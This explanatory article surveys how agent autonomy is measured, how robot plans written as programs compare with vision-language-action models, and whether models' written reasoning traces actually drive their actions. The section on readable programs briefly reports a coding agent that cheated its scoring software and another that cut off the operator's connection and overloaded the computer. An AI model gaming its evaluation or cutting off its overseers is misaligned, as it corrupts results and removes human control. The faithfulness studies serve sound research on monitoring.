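Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code more freedom as it improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy and capability rose together, so these figures can't separate their effects.

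Anthropic had Claude estimate the autonomy of actions by other companies' agents on a scale from 1 to 10, without fixed criteria for each score. Automated checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements.

In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to see whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex work. Outsiders can't easily check such findings because, as the newsletter Latent Space points out, Anthropic has usage data that nobody else has.

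### Two robots, opposite verdicts

Suppose a household owns two robots. One has two arms and cooks from spoken requests. It times several dishes to finish together, remembers what the family likes, and adjusts to unfamiliar utensils. Its owners have set it to ask for approval before every step, from opening the fridge to lifting a pan. The other is an ordinary robot vacuum that cleans the flat while everyone is out.

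| Measure | Cooking robot that asks before every step | Vacuum robot that works unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' level | L1 | L4, or L5 if it never calls for help |
| Bent: environmental interaction | Advanced | Threshold |
| Bent: goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | Threshold |
| Bent: temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Bent: learning and adaptation | Intermediate | Below Threshold |
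| Bent: autonomy | Threshold or Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Interventions per step | 1 | Close to 0 |

The vacuum robot's ratings on the five dimensions follow Bent's description of a standard model. The cooking robot is imaginary, and its ratings use the same levels.

The vacuum robot ranks far above the cooking robot on Feng and colleagues' scale. The cooking robot suggests actions and waits for its owner's permission each time, which fits L1 better than L4. An L4 user is called an "approver", but the agent contacts them only when it can't continue alone. L1 isn't an exact fit, because an L1 user also makes the long-term plan and this robot makes its own.

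The cooking robot rates at least as high as the vacuum robot on all of Bent's dimensions except possibly autonomy. Its autonomy rating depends on which part of Bent's definition the rater emphasises. Being under constant guidance suggests Threshold, but if the robot can work out what to do when a pan boils over, its error handling suggests Intermediate.

If the owners switched off the approval setting, the cooking robot would immediately move from L1 to L4 or L5, but its ratings on Bent's dimensions other than autonomy would stay the same.

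### Can a capability benchmark measure autonomy?

The cooking robot would get the same score on a benchmark that counts completed tasks before and after its owners change the setting, provided they approve every sensible step. Feng and colleagues make the same argument about software agents and propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The evaluators choose a pass mark and first run the agent alone. An agent that passes is L5. Otherwise, they repeat the test with a user who can approve or reject actions, then one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent passes. Logs of the user's involvement help determine the level.

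This measures how much help the agent needs, which isn't quite the same as how much freedom its designers or owners give it. In the first round, the cooking robot would fail because it would wait for an approval that never came. In the second, it would pass if a user approved every step, and the evaluators might rate it L4 unless they noticed in the logs how often it had asked for approval. If they switched off the approval setting for the test, the robot might pass without help and count as L5.

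A robot's level also depends on the pass mark. A vacuum robot that completes 90% of its test runs alone would be L5 if the pass mark were 85%, but not if it were 95%.

Benchmarks also commonly measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this with the 99.9th percentile of Claude's uninterrupted working time, about 42 minutes, but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude actually worked. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use task length as a rough measure of goal complexity. It is better suited to that than to measuring autonomy, because a person could approve every step of a five-hour task.

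### The trouble with averages

Averaging the five dimensions into one number can hide differences in autonomy. If Threshold counts as 1, Intermediate as 2, Advanced as 3 and anything lower as 0, the cooking robot averages 2.0 or 2.2, depending on its autonomy rating, and the vacuum robot averages 1.2. The cooking robot therefore scores as much more agentic, even though it can do nothing without permission and the vacuum robot works alone.

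That may be right if agenticness is a broad concept, but it makes the average a poor measure of autonomy. If the cooking robot's autonomy rose from Threshold to Intermediate because its owners stopped approving its actions, its average would increase by only 0.2. Raptis and colleagues' averages have the same weakness, because autonomy is only one of the four characteristics they combine.

Numbering the levels also assumes that all the steps between them are equally large, but nobody has shown that going from Threshold to Intermediate memory adds as much agenticness as going from Intermediate to Advanced manipulation. The dimensions are not independent either. Bent notes that better memory can help a system learn, plan and model its surroundings, so one improvement might raise several ratings.

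*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) plots Shavit and colleagues' four characteristics on separate axes of a radar chart instead of adding them into a total. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly give each system a profile of four ratings. Systems are harder to rank by profile than by total, but a profile shows whether two systems differ in supervision or in something else.

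*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores software and physical agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible their actions are. It averages the scores, but a single 3 is enough to put a system in the highest of three risk tiers, even if the other eleven scores are 1s and the average is only 1.17. A rating of L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale also puts a system in the highest tier. These rules are sensible for deciding which systems need a closer look, but they can group together systems with very different risks. A vacuum robot rated L5 would be in the same tier as a system that moves a company's money without oversight.

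### Would two raters agree?

Many of these measures require someone to choose a level, and there is little evidence about how consistently people do this. Bent describes the example ratings as "purely illustrative" and gives several as a range, such as "intermediate to advanced". In Liu and colleagues' framework, the person who fills in the form chooses the autonomy level.

Researchers disagree about which systems to include. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an agentic profile to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse. Flehmig and colleagues plot ChatGPT on their radar chart but say it wouldn't count as agentic by itself. Bent excludes simple chatbots because they have no lasting effect on their environment and no persistent picture of its state.

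Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved in an action, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of actions had a person "in the loop" as an upper bound. These errors would make agents look less autonomous than they are.

A basic test would be to have two people rate the same robots separately and compare the results. Simple agreement could be misleading, because two careless raters who call most robots highly autonomous will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

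κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each rater gives High autonomy to 22 of 30 robots, the same proportion as in Raptis and colleagues' review, and the raters agree on 24 of the 30, or 80%. Chance alone would produce about 61% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Measures on physical robots

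The oldest scales come from work with physical machines. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about underwater vehicles, and the car industry's levels describe cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles include a Waymo self-driving car. But assigning a level to a machine doesn't test whether the level predicts how the machine behaves or how well people understand it.

The newer measures come mostly from software. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that researches a question on a computer, and Claude Code edits programs. Anthropic's wider sample includes requests to move containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, with an average autonomy score of 2.9, but the company couldn't tell whether actions in its data were real or simulated. Many of the navigation tests that Lassiter and Bent describe "spawn" an agent in an unfamiliar environment, as simulators do. SPL would work just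 as well on a physical robot if someone measured its route and knew the shortest one.

An assisted evaluation would be harder to run with a robot in a kitchen. It can take five rounds to establish that an agent is L1. Evaluators can restore a computer's files between rounds, but if a robot breaks a jug in the first round, the second round starts under different conditions.

Counting interventions is more practical, but the result depends on the unit. Suppose a person corrects a robot once during a minute of work. If the robot is a planner-and-skills system that carries out ten skills in that minute, and each skill counts as a step, it has 0.1 interventions per step. If it is a VLA that sends 20 motor commands a second, and each command counts as a step, it has about 0.0008. The person did the same amount of supervising, but the VLA appears more than a hundred times as autonomous. Interventions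 per hour or per completed task would compare the designs more fairly.

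## What is gained and lost when the robot's plan is a readable program?

In a planner-and-skills system, each step is something a person can read, such as "pick up the bottle". Builders usually write the steps as a list of skill names, a computer program or a behaviour tree. The robot carries out this text directly, so if someone changes "left shelf" to "right shelf" in the program, the arm goes to the right shelf. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such line to change, and if it writes a reasoning trace, the trace may not affect the movement.

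Some early researchers gave up the readable program because a neural network succeeded more often. In newer results, programs beat VLAs on some kinds of task and lose on others, and much depends on which language model writes the program and which commands it can use.

### A list of steps with two scores each

Ahn and colleagues multiply SayCan's two scores for each skill because they assume that a skill that fails makes no progress:

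chance that a skill advances the request ∝ p(skill succeeds | scene) × p(skill's label | request)

In the bottle-of-water example, SayCan first chose to find a bottle. The table continues the example, again with hypothetical scores. The robot picks up the bottle, but it slips out of the gripper.

| Moment | Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in view | "pick up the bottle of water" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
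| Bottle in view | "bring it to you" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| After the slip, value function correct | "pick up the bottle of water" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| After the slip, value function correct | "bring it to you" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| After the slip, value function wrong | "pick up the bottle of water" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| After the slip, value function wrong | "bring it to you" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

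The language model's input includes the attempt to pick up the bottle but not its result, so after the slip the model favours bringing the bottle to the person. The robot tries again if the value function detects that the gripper is empty; otherwise it drives to the person without the bottle. Someone who reads the scores can trace the mistake to the score of 0.70, but can't tell why the value function failed to detect the empty gripper.

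The scores also made the robot better at planning. Across 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time. Without the value function, this fell to 67%. The rate was 74% when the language model wrote a plan freely and the software replaced each step with the most similar skill. This method also lost the scores that show which options the robot considered.

But a correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result, so reading the plan wasn't enough to tell whether the robot would succeed. SayCan completed 74% of the requests in the mock kitchen. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly 81% of the time but completed only 60% of the requests. The gap between planning and execution was largest when Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer. All 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

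### From a list to a program

A robot limited to a fixed list of skills cannot move a can "a bit to the right" unless someone has already built a skill for that. A program lets it read the can's position, add ten centimetres and move the gripper there.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) had language models complete Python programs for household tasks. The prompt lists the robot's actions as functions, names the objects in the room and gives a few example programs. The examples contain comments, which describe the next few lines in ordinary English, and assertions, which check a condition before the robot continues. For instance, before the robot puts salmon in a microwave, an assertion checks that the door is open, and the robot opens it if it isn't.

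The team ran ten tasks five times each in a simulated home. GPT-3 completed 34% of them and Codex, a related model trained on code, completed 40%. When the prompt described the actions and examples in plain language, GPT-3 completed none, although it met 42% of the individual goal conditions. Programs without comments or assertions succeeded 18% of the time, so comments and assertions, which help a person follow the program, also seem to have helped the model write one that worked.

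Comments can still mislead a reader, because the robot ignores them. A comment might describe a gentle grip above a line that closes the gripper at full force. Function names can mislead too, since the code inside a command called `place_gently` may not be gentle.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, let the language model write more of the control logic, including loops, arithmetic and new functions of its own. A short program in this style might look like this:

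```python
# bring me a bottle of water
bottle = find_object("bottle of water")
while not is_holding(bottle):
    open_gripper()
    move_gripper_to(bottle)
    close_gripper()
drive_to("person")
open_gripper()
```

Someone who reads this program before the robot moves can find two faults. If the arm can't grasp the bottle, the loop never ends. The last line also releases the bottle even if the person hasn't grabbed it. A programmer could fix each fault in a line or two, whereas changing a VLA's behavior usually means collecting more demonstrations and retraining it.

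People can also check a robot's explanation against its program. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a person asks the robot why it stopped, and it answers that it saw a banana. The program contains a loop that moves the robot until its detector finds a banana, so the answer is at least consistent with the code.

The extra flexibility helped with difficult requests. On long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for physical machines, reports these figures from the original study.

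Software can check a program too. Code as Policies rejects programs that import other code or contain certain risky commands, which protects the computer but wouldn't stop an arm from sweeping a glass off the table. NeSyRo, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, also checks the program against a formal description of the task and tests whether the conditions for each skill hold. If it can't tell, it has the robot look before acting. On a real arm that could see only part of its surroundings, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials and took 7 irreversible actions, compared with 10.6% and 53 for Code as Policies.

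### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree makes it easier to see how a robot reacts when something goes wrong. A small tree for the bottle of water could look like this:

```
Fallback
├── Does the person have the bottle?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Is the bottle in the gripper?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Find the bottle
    │       └── Pick up the bottle
    └── Hand the bottle to the person
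```

The robot goes through the tree from the top many times a second, and each pass is called a "tick". Every condition or action returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

On the first tick, neither the person nor the gripper has the bottle, so the robot starts looking for it. Once the bottle is in the gripper, the inner fallback succeeds and the robot heads towards the person. If the bottle slips out on the way, the condition "Is the bottle in the gripper?" fails on the next tick, and the robot goes back to find it. A reader can predict this reaction from the tree.

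Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, combined a behavior tree with GPT-4. GPT-4 interprets a typed request and activates part of the tree, which then runs modules for tasks such as following a person or recognising hand gestures. On real robots, including a four-legged Spot and a small drone, the system interpreted and carried out requests with about 94% accuracy. GPT-4 can also turn a failure report into an explanation for the user. But a reader of the tree can see only what the modules that recognise people and gestures return, not how they work.

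Behaviour trees suit small language models because the format leaves less room for error. Li and colleagues describe BTGenBot-2, a one-billion-parameter model that writes behaviour trees and completed up to 90% of 52 simulated tasks. Designers can also combine programs with behaviour trees. Code-BT, a system covered in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), converts programs written by a language model into behaviour trees.

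### An early case for giving up the program

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RobotGPT*, found that a neural network could do much better than the programs it learned from. They had ChatGPT write programs for eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and arranging bottles on a tray, and tested each task in 25 random scenes. The programs succeeded in 77 of 200 attempts, or 38.5%. A network trained on demonstrations from ChatGPT's programs succeeded in 183, or 91.5%. The gap was widest when the robot moved eight blocks from a table onto a tray. The programs succeeded at this in 5 of 25 attempts, and the network succeeded in 24.

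The comparison gave the network an advantage, so its better results don't show that readability itself hurts performance. Jin and colleagues trained the network only on programs that had passed a test, after up to three rounds of correction, and people checked the tests. In the direct condition, ChatGPT wrote its programs with a setting that makes its output vary, so the same prompt could produce a good program or a bad one. The comparison had no third condition in which the robot reused programs that had passed, so it can't show whether the network did better because it was a network or because its training data excluded the bad programs.

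The network was also less reliable outside the simulator. On a real arm it succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts, and most failures came from imprecise placement.

### Short programs hide more

How readable a program is depends partly on the commands it can call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared high-level and low-level commands using 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. With high-level commands, one call might find a good grip on an object. With low-level commands, the program has to find the object in the camera image, work out where to hold it and calculate the arm's joint angles.

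Success rose steadily as the commands became more high-level. The programs also became shorter, so the most successful version in this experiment was also the easiest to read. But it was easier to read partly because it left out detail. A low-level program shows how the robot decides where to grip a cube, while a high-level one shows only that it requested a grip. Fu and colleagues also found that low-level programs could express behaviour that the fixed commands ruled out, such as trying another way to locate an object when the first fails.

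The models were then allowed to run a program, observe the result and write another. Text output and error messages improved the results of most models. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone. The best results came when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene. With this kind of feedback, programs built from low-level commands could match those built from high-level ones.

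No model matched the human experts' programs, which averaged 88.5%, on its first attempt. The experts had an advantage because only they could test and debug their programs. Agents that can also test and debug have since closed the gap. Li and colleagues report that OpenRUA, which gives a coding agent little more than a terminal and access to the robot's standard software, reached 99.0% on this benchmark with Claude Opus 5.

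*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed the specialised vision and grasping modules. Its agents receive ordinary camera images, choose points in them and use geometry tools to estimate where things are. Nine combinations of model and agent software each tried 25 simulated tasks three times, for a total of 675 attempts.

| Model and agent software | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
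|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 73.3% | 22 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own software | 49.3% | 19 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 of 25 |
| Weakest of the nine | 2.7% | not listed here |

The benchmark uses one fixed scene per task, so the scores don't show how well the agents would handle a different arrangement. Even the fastest combination, GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI, took a median of about eight minutes per attempt.

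Without the specialised modules, the program contains fewer opaque calls, but part of the decision is still unreadable. The language model now has to identify which point in the image belongs to the handle of a cup. The program may record the coordinates the model chose, but the reason for choosing them is inside the model.

### Write the program first, then freeze it

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what was missing from the RobotGPT experiment. A coding agent develops the program before the robot needs it. The agent edits a collection of files, runs the program in a simulator, studies the failures and tries again. The software keeps versions that do better than their predecessors, including some that are good at only a few tasks. At the end, the software picks the version with the best average, and the robot runs that version without further changes to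 the code.

On the same seven tasks that Fu and colleagues used, the frozen program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%). CaP-Agent0, a system from the CaP-X project that rewrites its program during the task, reached 68.3%. Its success fell to 24% when it had to write the program in one turn and could not revise it. RobotGPT's direct condition was similar to this one-turn test, so the weakness Jin and colleagues found may have been due more to the programs being untested than to the use of programs.

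Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tested their program on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar household tasks by moving the objects or setting a new goal. Their program succeeded in 45.0% of trials, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 and, among VLAs, 12.8% for π0.5 and 0% for OpenVLA.

Program structure made some difference. Li and colleagues report that programs split across several files reached 70.0% on the seven tasks, compared with 63.9% for programs in a single file. Behaviour trees reached 33.9%, and finite-state machines, which list the robot's possible states and the transitions between them, reached 18.1%. Different language models wrote the trees and state machines, so it is unclear how much the simpler formats contributed to their lower scores.

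### Programs compared with VLAs

Li and colleagues gathered comparisons between programs and "end-to-end policies", a term for VLAs and other networks that produce movements without first writing a program. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Programs | End-to-end policies |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, new goals | ASPIRE 67%, Encore 96% | π0.5 at most 1% as first published, 11% to 61% after a correction |
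| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved, one group of tasks | CaP-Agent0 26% | π0.5 38% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved, three groups of tasks | ASPIRE 77% | π0.5 25% |
| Eight familiar LIBERO tasks | RoboPro 52%, Code as Policies 15% | OpenVLA 65% |
| Four original LIBERO groups | RAX 98.5% | Best of nine policies 98.8% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block in a 2D simulator | Program by Claude Code 97% | Diffusion Policy 63% |

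Programs compare best with end-to-end policies when the goal changes. If a program puts a pot on the stove and someone now wants it on the left burner, changing the target in the code may be enough. A vision-language-action model (VLA) trained only on the old goal may still put the pot in the old place. End-to-end policies usually do better on tasks they have seen demonstrated, although recent programs have nearly matched them on the LIBERO benchmark and outperformed one on the T-shaped block task.

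The first published scores exaggerated the programs' lead. LIBERO-PRO's software took each instruction from a file name that still described the old goal, so it gave the VLA the instruction for one task and scored it on another. With the right instruction, a version of π0.5 scored between 11% and 61%, depending on the group of tasks. This fault probably also lowered the 12.8% score that Elmaaroufi and colleagues cite for π0.5, since half of the conditions they used involve new goals.

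Researchers have also chosen conditions that tend to favour programs. LIBERO-PRO can also change the appearance of objects or the wording of a request. VLAs stay fairly stable when it does, but the comparisons on that benchmark mostly leave out these changes.

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of system more directly, using the same simulated household scenes and scoring rules for both. The requests depended on spatial language, such as "the second tool from the left". Each language model could practise on ten training episodes per task before the team froze its program.

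| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% |
| Program by GPT-6 | 47.3% |
| VLA shown the correct target in the image | 44.8% |
| Program by Gemini 3 | 33.3% |
| VLA | 27.9% |
| Program by Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% |

The best program did better than the VLA even when the VLA had the correct target marked in the image. But which language model was used mattered more than whether the robot ran a program or a VLA. All the programs used the same commands and vision tools, yet their scores ranged from about 5% to 51% depending on the model.

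Tasks that depend on touch show the same sensitivity. Li and colleagues cite a case in which code from Gemini Robotics-ER never succeeded in folding a dress. ASPIRE, a system that repairs its own programs, fitted a nut in only 9% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6, but in all of them with Opus 5.5. In another study, a model's programs turned a door handle in all ten trials when they could read the forces on a real arm, but only once without force data. Poor results on such tasks may therefore come from the robot's sensors or the model rather than from writing the behaviour as code.

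Speed depends on whether the system calls the language model during the task. CaP-X took a median of 845 seconds per LIBERO-PRO attempt because it kept calling the model. RAX, which explores a task first and then freezes its program, took 17 minutes to first succeed at one task, but the finished program spent only about six seconds per attempt generating actions.

### Where the reading stops

In the sample program for the bottle of water, `find_object` would usually be a neural network. If it returned a bottle of vinegar, the robot would bring vinegar, and the program would look the same. A reader could see from a log that the robot had found the wrong bottle, but not why. Liang and colleagues' programs have a similar hidden part, a trained network that produces the movement when a command puts one object on another. RHO's programs also call networks to recognise objects and choose grips.

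Handing part of a task from readable code to a learned model can make a robot more successful, which gives designers a reason to hide more of its behaviour. In SO-101 Bench, a test that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts when it wrote ordinary control code, and in 51 when its code passed the grasping to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA alone succeeded in 32. In the combined design, a reader could follow the order of the steps but not how the robot carried out the grasp.

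A readable command doesn't determine what happens when the robot carries it out. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other inputs, points out that code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and chance. The command `close_gripper()` is the same whether the bottle is dry or wet, but a wet bottle may slip. Lyu and colleagues found attempts in which the robot completed its movements but failed the task.

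Length also limits how much a readable program helps. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call their programs "highly interpretable and debuggable", and a person could open a file and follow any line. But a machine wrote these programs, which spread code for choosing tasks, estimating positions, gripping objects and retrying after failures over several files. People who use a coding agent to save time may be tempted to look only at the final score instead of reading all that code.

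A program can get a good score by exploiting the test, and a person who reads the code might notice this even if the score doesn't show it. In early versions of RHO, the coding agent cheated, and the team had to separate the agent from the software that scored its work. Li and colleagues also mention a preliminary run in which the agent cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer.

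A program that changes during the task is harder to supervise, even if every version is short. CaP-Agent0 can call a language model up to 66 times in one attempt. A person may approve the first version and then watch the robot run one they have never seen. But revisions can be very useful. In VLCP, a system that writes a short control program from camera images, success across 57 simulated tasks rose from 3.5% to 35.1% when the model could rewrite the program during the attempt.

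Some agents control the robot directly instead of writing a plan. In a benchmark called Embodied First Exam, coding agents could choose how to control a simulated robot. They moved it directly in 61% of attempts when the simulator paused while they thought, but used a program in 97% of attempts when the simulator kept running. Direct control leaves a record of the commands, but a person can't read the whole plan beforehand because it doesn't exist yet.

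Freezing the program gives a person time to read it and lets the robot work alone afterwards. ACE-CaP-0, which develops its programs on two real arms, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks with no person or language model involved during the run. But the preparation can be slow. PyRUA-REAL, also on two real arms, took about 1.5 hours to first succeed at storing blocks and about 45 hours to first succeed at pushing a T-shaped block into place. After 240 hours, it still had no frozen program that could plug in an Ethernet cable.

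## Does the reasoning a robot writes determine what it does?

The reasoning trace that a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes may have little effect on what the robot does next. In 2026 several teams tested this by editing the traces and checking whether the robot or car acted differently. Some models did, but at least one acted exactly the same with a scrambled trace as with a sensible one.

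### How a model learns to write before it acts

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced embodied chain-of-thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, and the embodied kind also covers the robot's surroundings and movements. The team added written reasoning to existing recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images with movements. Other trained networks supplied the details of this reasoning, such as the plan, the current subtask, the direction of motion and the positions of objects in the image. The team then trained a VLA to predict the reasoning tokens followed directly by the action tokens.

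For the bottle of water, a trace of this kind might read: "Plan: find the bottle, pick it up, take it to the person. Now: pick up the bottle. Move: left and down." If o is what the robot observes (including the instruction), z is the trace and a is the action, the model's probabilities have two parts:

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The last term contains both z and o, so training can produce a model that acts on the images and hardly uses the trace. The training data don't prevent this, because the software generated each trace to fit a movement that had already happened. A network that imitates both the traces and the movements will tend to write text that matches its movements, whether or not the text causes them.

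One early result suggested that the reasoning a robot writes does determine what it does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski's team used a person's feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

### Reasoning can help without being faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system chose its action. A model can have one without the other. For example, learning to write about traffic lights might train a network to notice them, which would improve the car's driving even if what it wrote at a junction had no effect on its braking. Faithful reasoning may not improve performance, because a car that always acts on what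 it writes will do so even when what it writes is false.

The team compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. Only one had gone through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. That version often predicted a better path even where an annotator found its written reasoning the same or worse, so better driving didn't indicate better reasoning.

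Agreement between the text and the action isn't good evidence of faithfulness either. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's written intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched what it did in a driving simulator. For ORION, a model trained on data from that simulator, the two matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rate fell as low as 13%.

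The ranking reversed when the researchers replaced the traces. They took a trace that had accompanied braking in ORION and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres, compared with 0.429 metres for the same words in random order and 0.846 metres for a string that repeated "depicts", a word found in all of ORION's traces on that road. A trace with an instruction to accelerate made the car brake. So the text affects how ORION drives, but not through its meaning. The text and the driving probably match closely because both depend on the same images.

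Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. When given a trace about a car ahead, it drove 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds, even though the road was empty. The team also put obstacles in the simulator and inserted the false claim that the road was clear. Alpamayo then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It always stopped for both when it wrote its own traces. The false claim had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These figures may overstate the influence of the text, because Alpamayo was trained on real footage and may see less well in a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues treat them as upper bounds.

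### Editing the traces of four driving models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by testing ORION, AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo on real footage. They let each model write its reasoning trace, edited the trace, and had the model compute a path from the edited version with the same images and settings.

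They made five kinds of edit. Two removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision, by replacing it with a decision sentence from another scene, rewriting it with a mistake (such as "right" for "left"), or negating it with a fixed template.

A network may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, the team also had a language model paraphrase each trace, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

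Δ = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a false decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3, then Δ is 0.6 metres. A Δ near zero means the edit moved the path no more than a paraphrase would.

The researchers also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives each Δ as a percentage of that movement.

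| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION seem to need some reasoning text in the usual place, but its meaning matters less. The pattern is the opposite in Alpamayo-1.5, where deleting the reasoning trace moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while a false decision in the trace moved the path much further. The images may usually be enough for the model to find the same path, so that the text matters mainly when it conflicts with them.

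Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is only weakly linked to action. That is a fair reading for AutoVLA and ORION, but they compare the effect of reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras, which removes nearly everything a car needs to drive. An effect 19% as large from a single sentence is therefore considerable. In Alpamayo-1.5, the mistaken decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did.

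The team then compared the unedited traces with the unedited paths. On DriveLM scenes, when AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may wrongly count some small manoeuvres as mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. If the result holds, AutoVLA's traces would help a passenger predict where the car will go, although editing them would do little to redirect it. Alpamayo-1.5's traces would be a poor guide to its direction, but a person could change its path by rewriting them.

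In a further test, the researchers erased from the footage an object that the model had named in its trace, such as a stopped truck. The model never treated the missing object as present in its new traces, so the text did depend on the images. But the new path didn't always fit the new text. In one scene, erasing the object changed Alpamayo-1.5's written plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

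### A false trace in a car park

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of an edited trace. The researchers, at the carmaker Li Auto, trained a model to navigate underground car parks. The model looks at an image, writes about the signs and arrows, and then gives a command such as "turn right". When the researchers replaced every trace with the same short text about an exit on the right, the model's F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The score reaches 100% only if the model makes no wrong choices and misses no right ones.

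A fixed text about the wrong scene might simply have confused the model, so in a second test the team kept the model's own trace and reversed only the directions in its decision. The score fell to 16.80%.

Both results show that the text controlled the command, but it is less clear that the reasoning did, because these traces end with the decision itself. In one edited example, the text mentions a left-turn sign for the lift and then concludes that the car should turn right. Lin and colleagues argue that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and isn't just matching words, but a model that copied the last direction it had written would fail in the same way. The tests show that the final line determines the command, but not whether the sign and the arrows determined that line. A trace like this could therefore reliably predict what the car will do but give the wrong reason for it.

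The effect was much smaller in a second task, where the model had to drive towards a target, such as a parked silver SUV, and its output was a path of five points for the car to pass through. A false trace raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Reversing the direction words in the trace raised it to 1.88 metres, although some traces contained few such words.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

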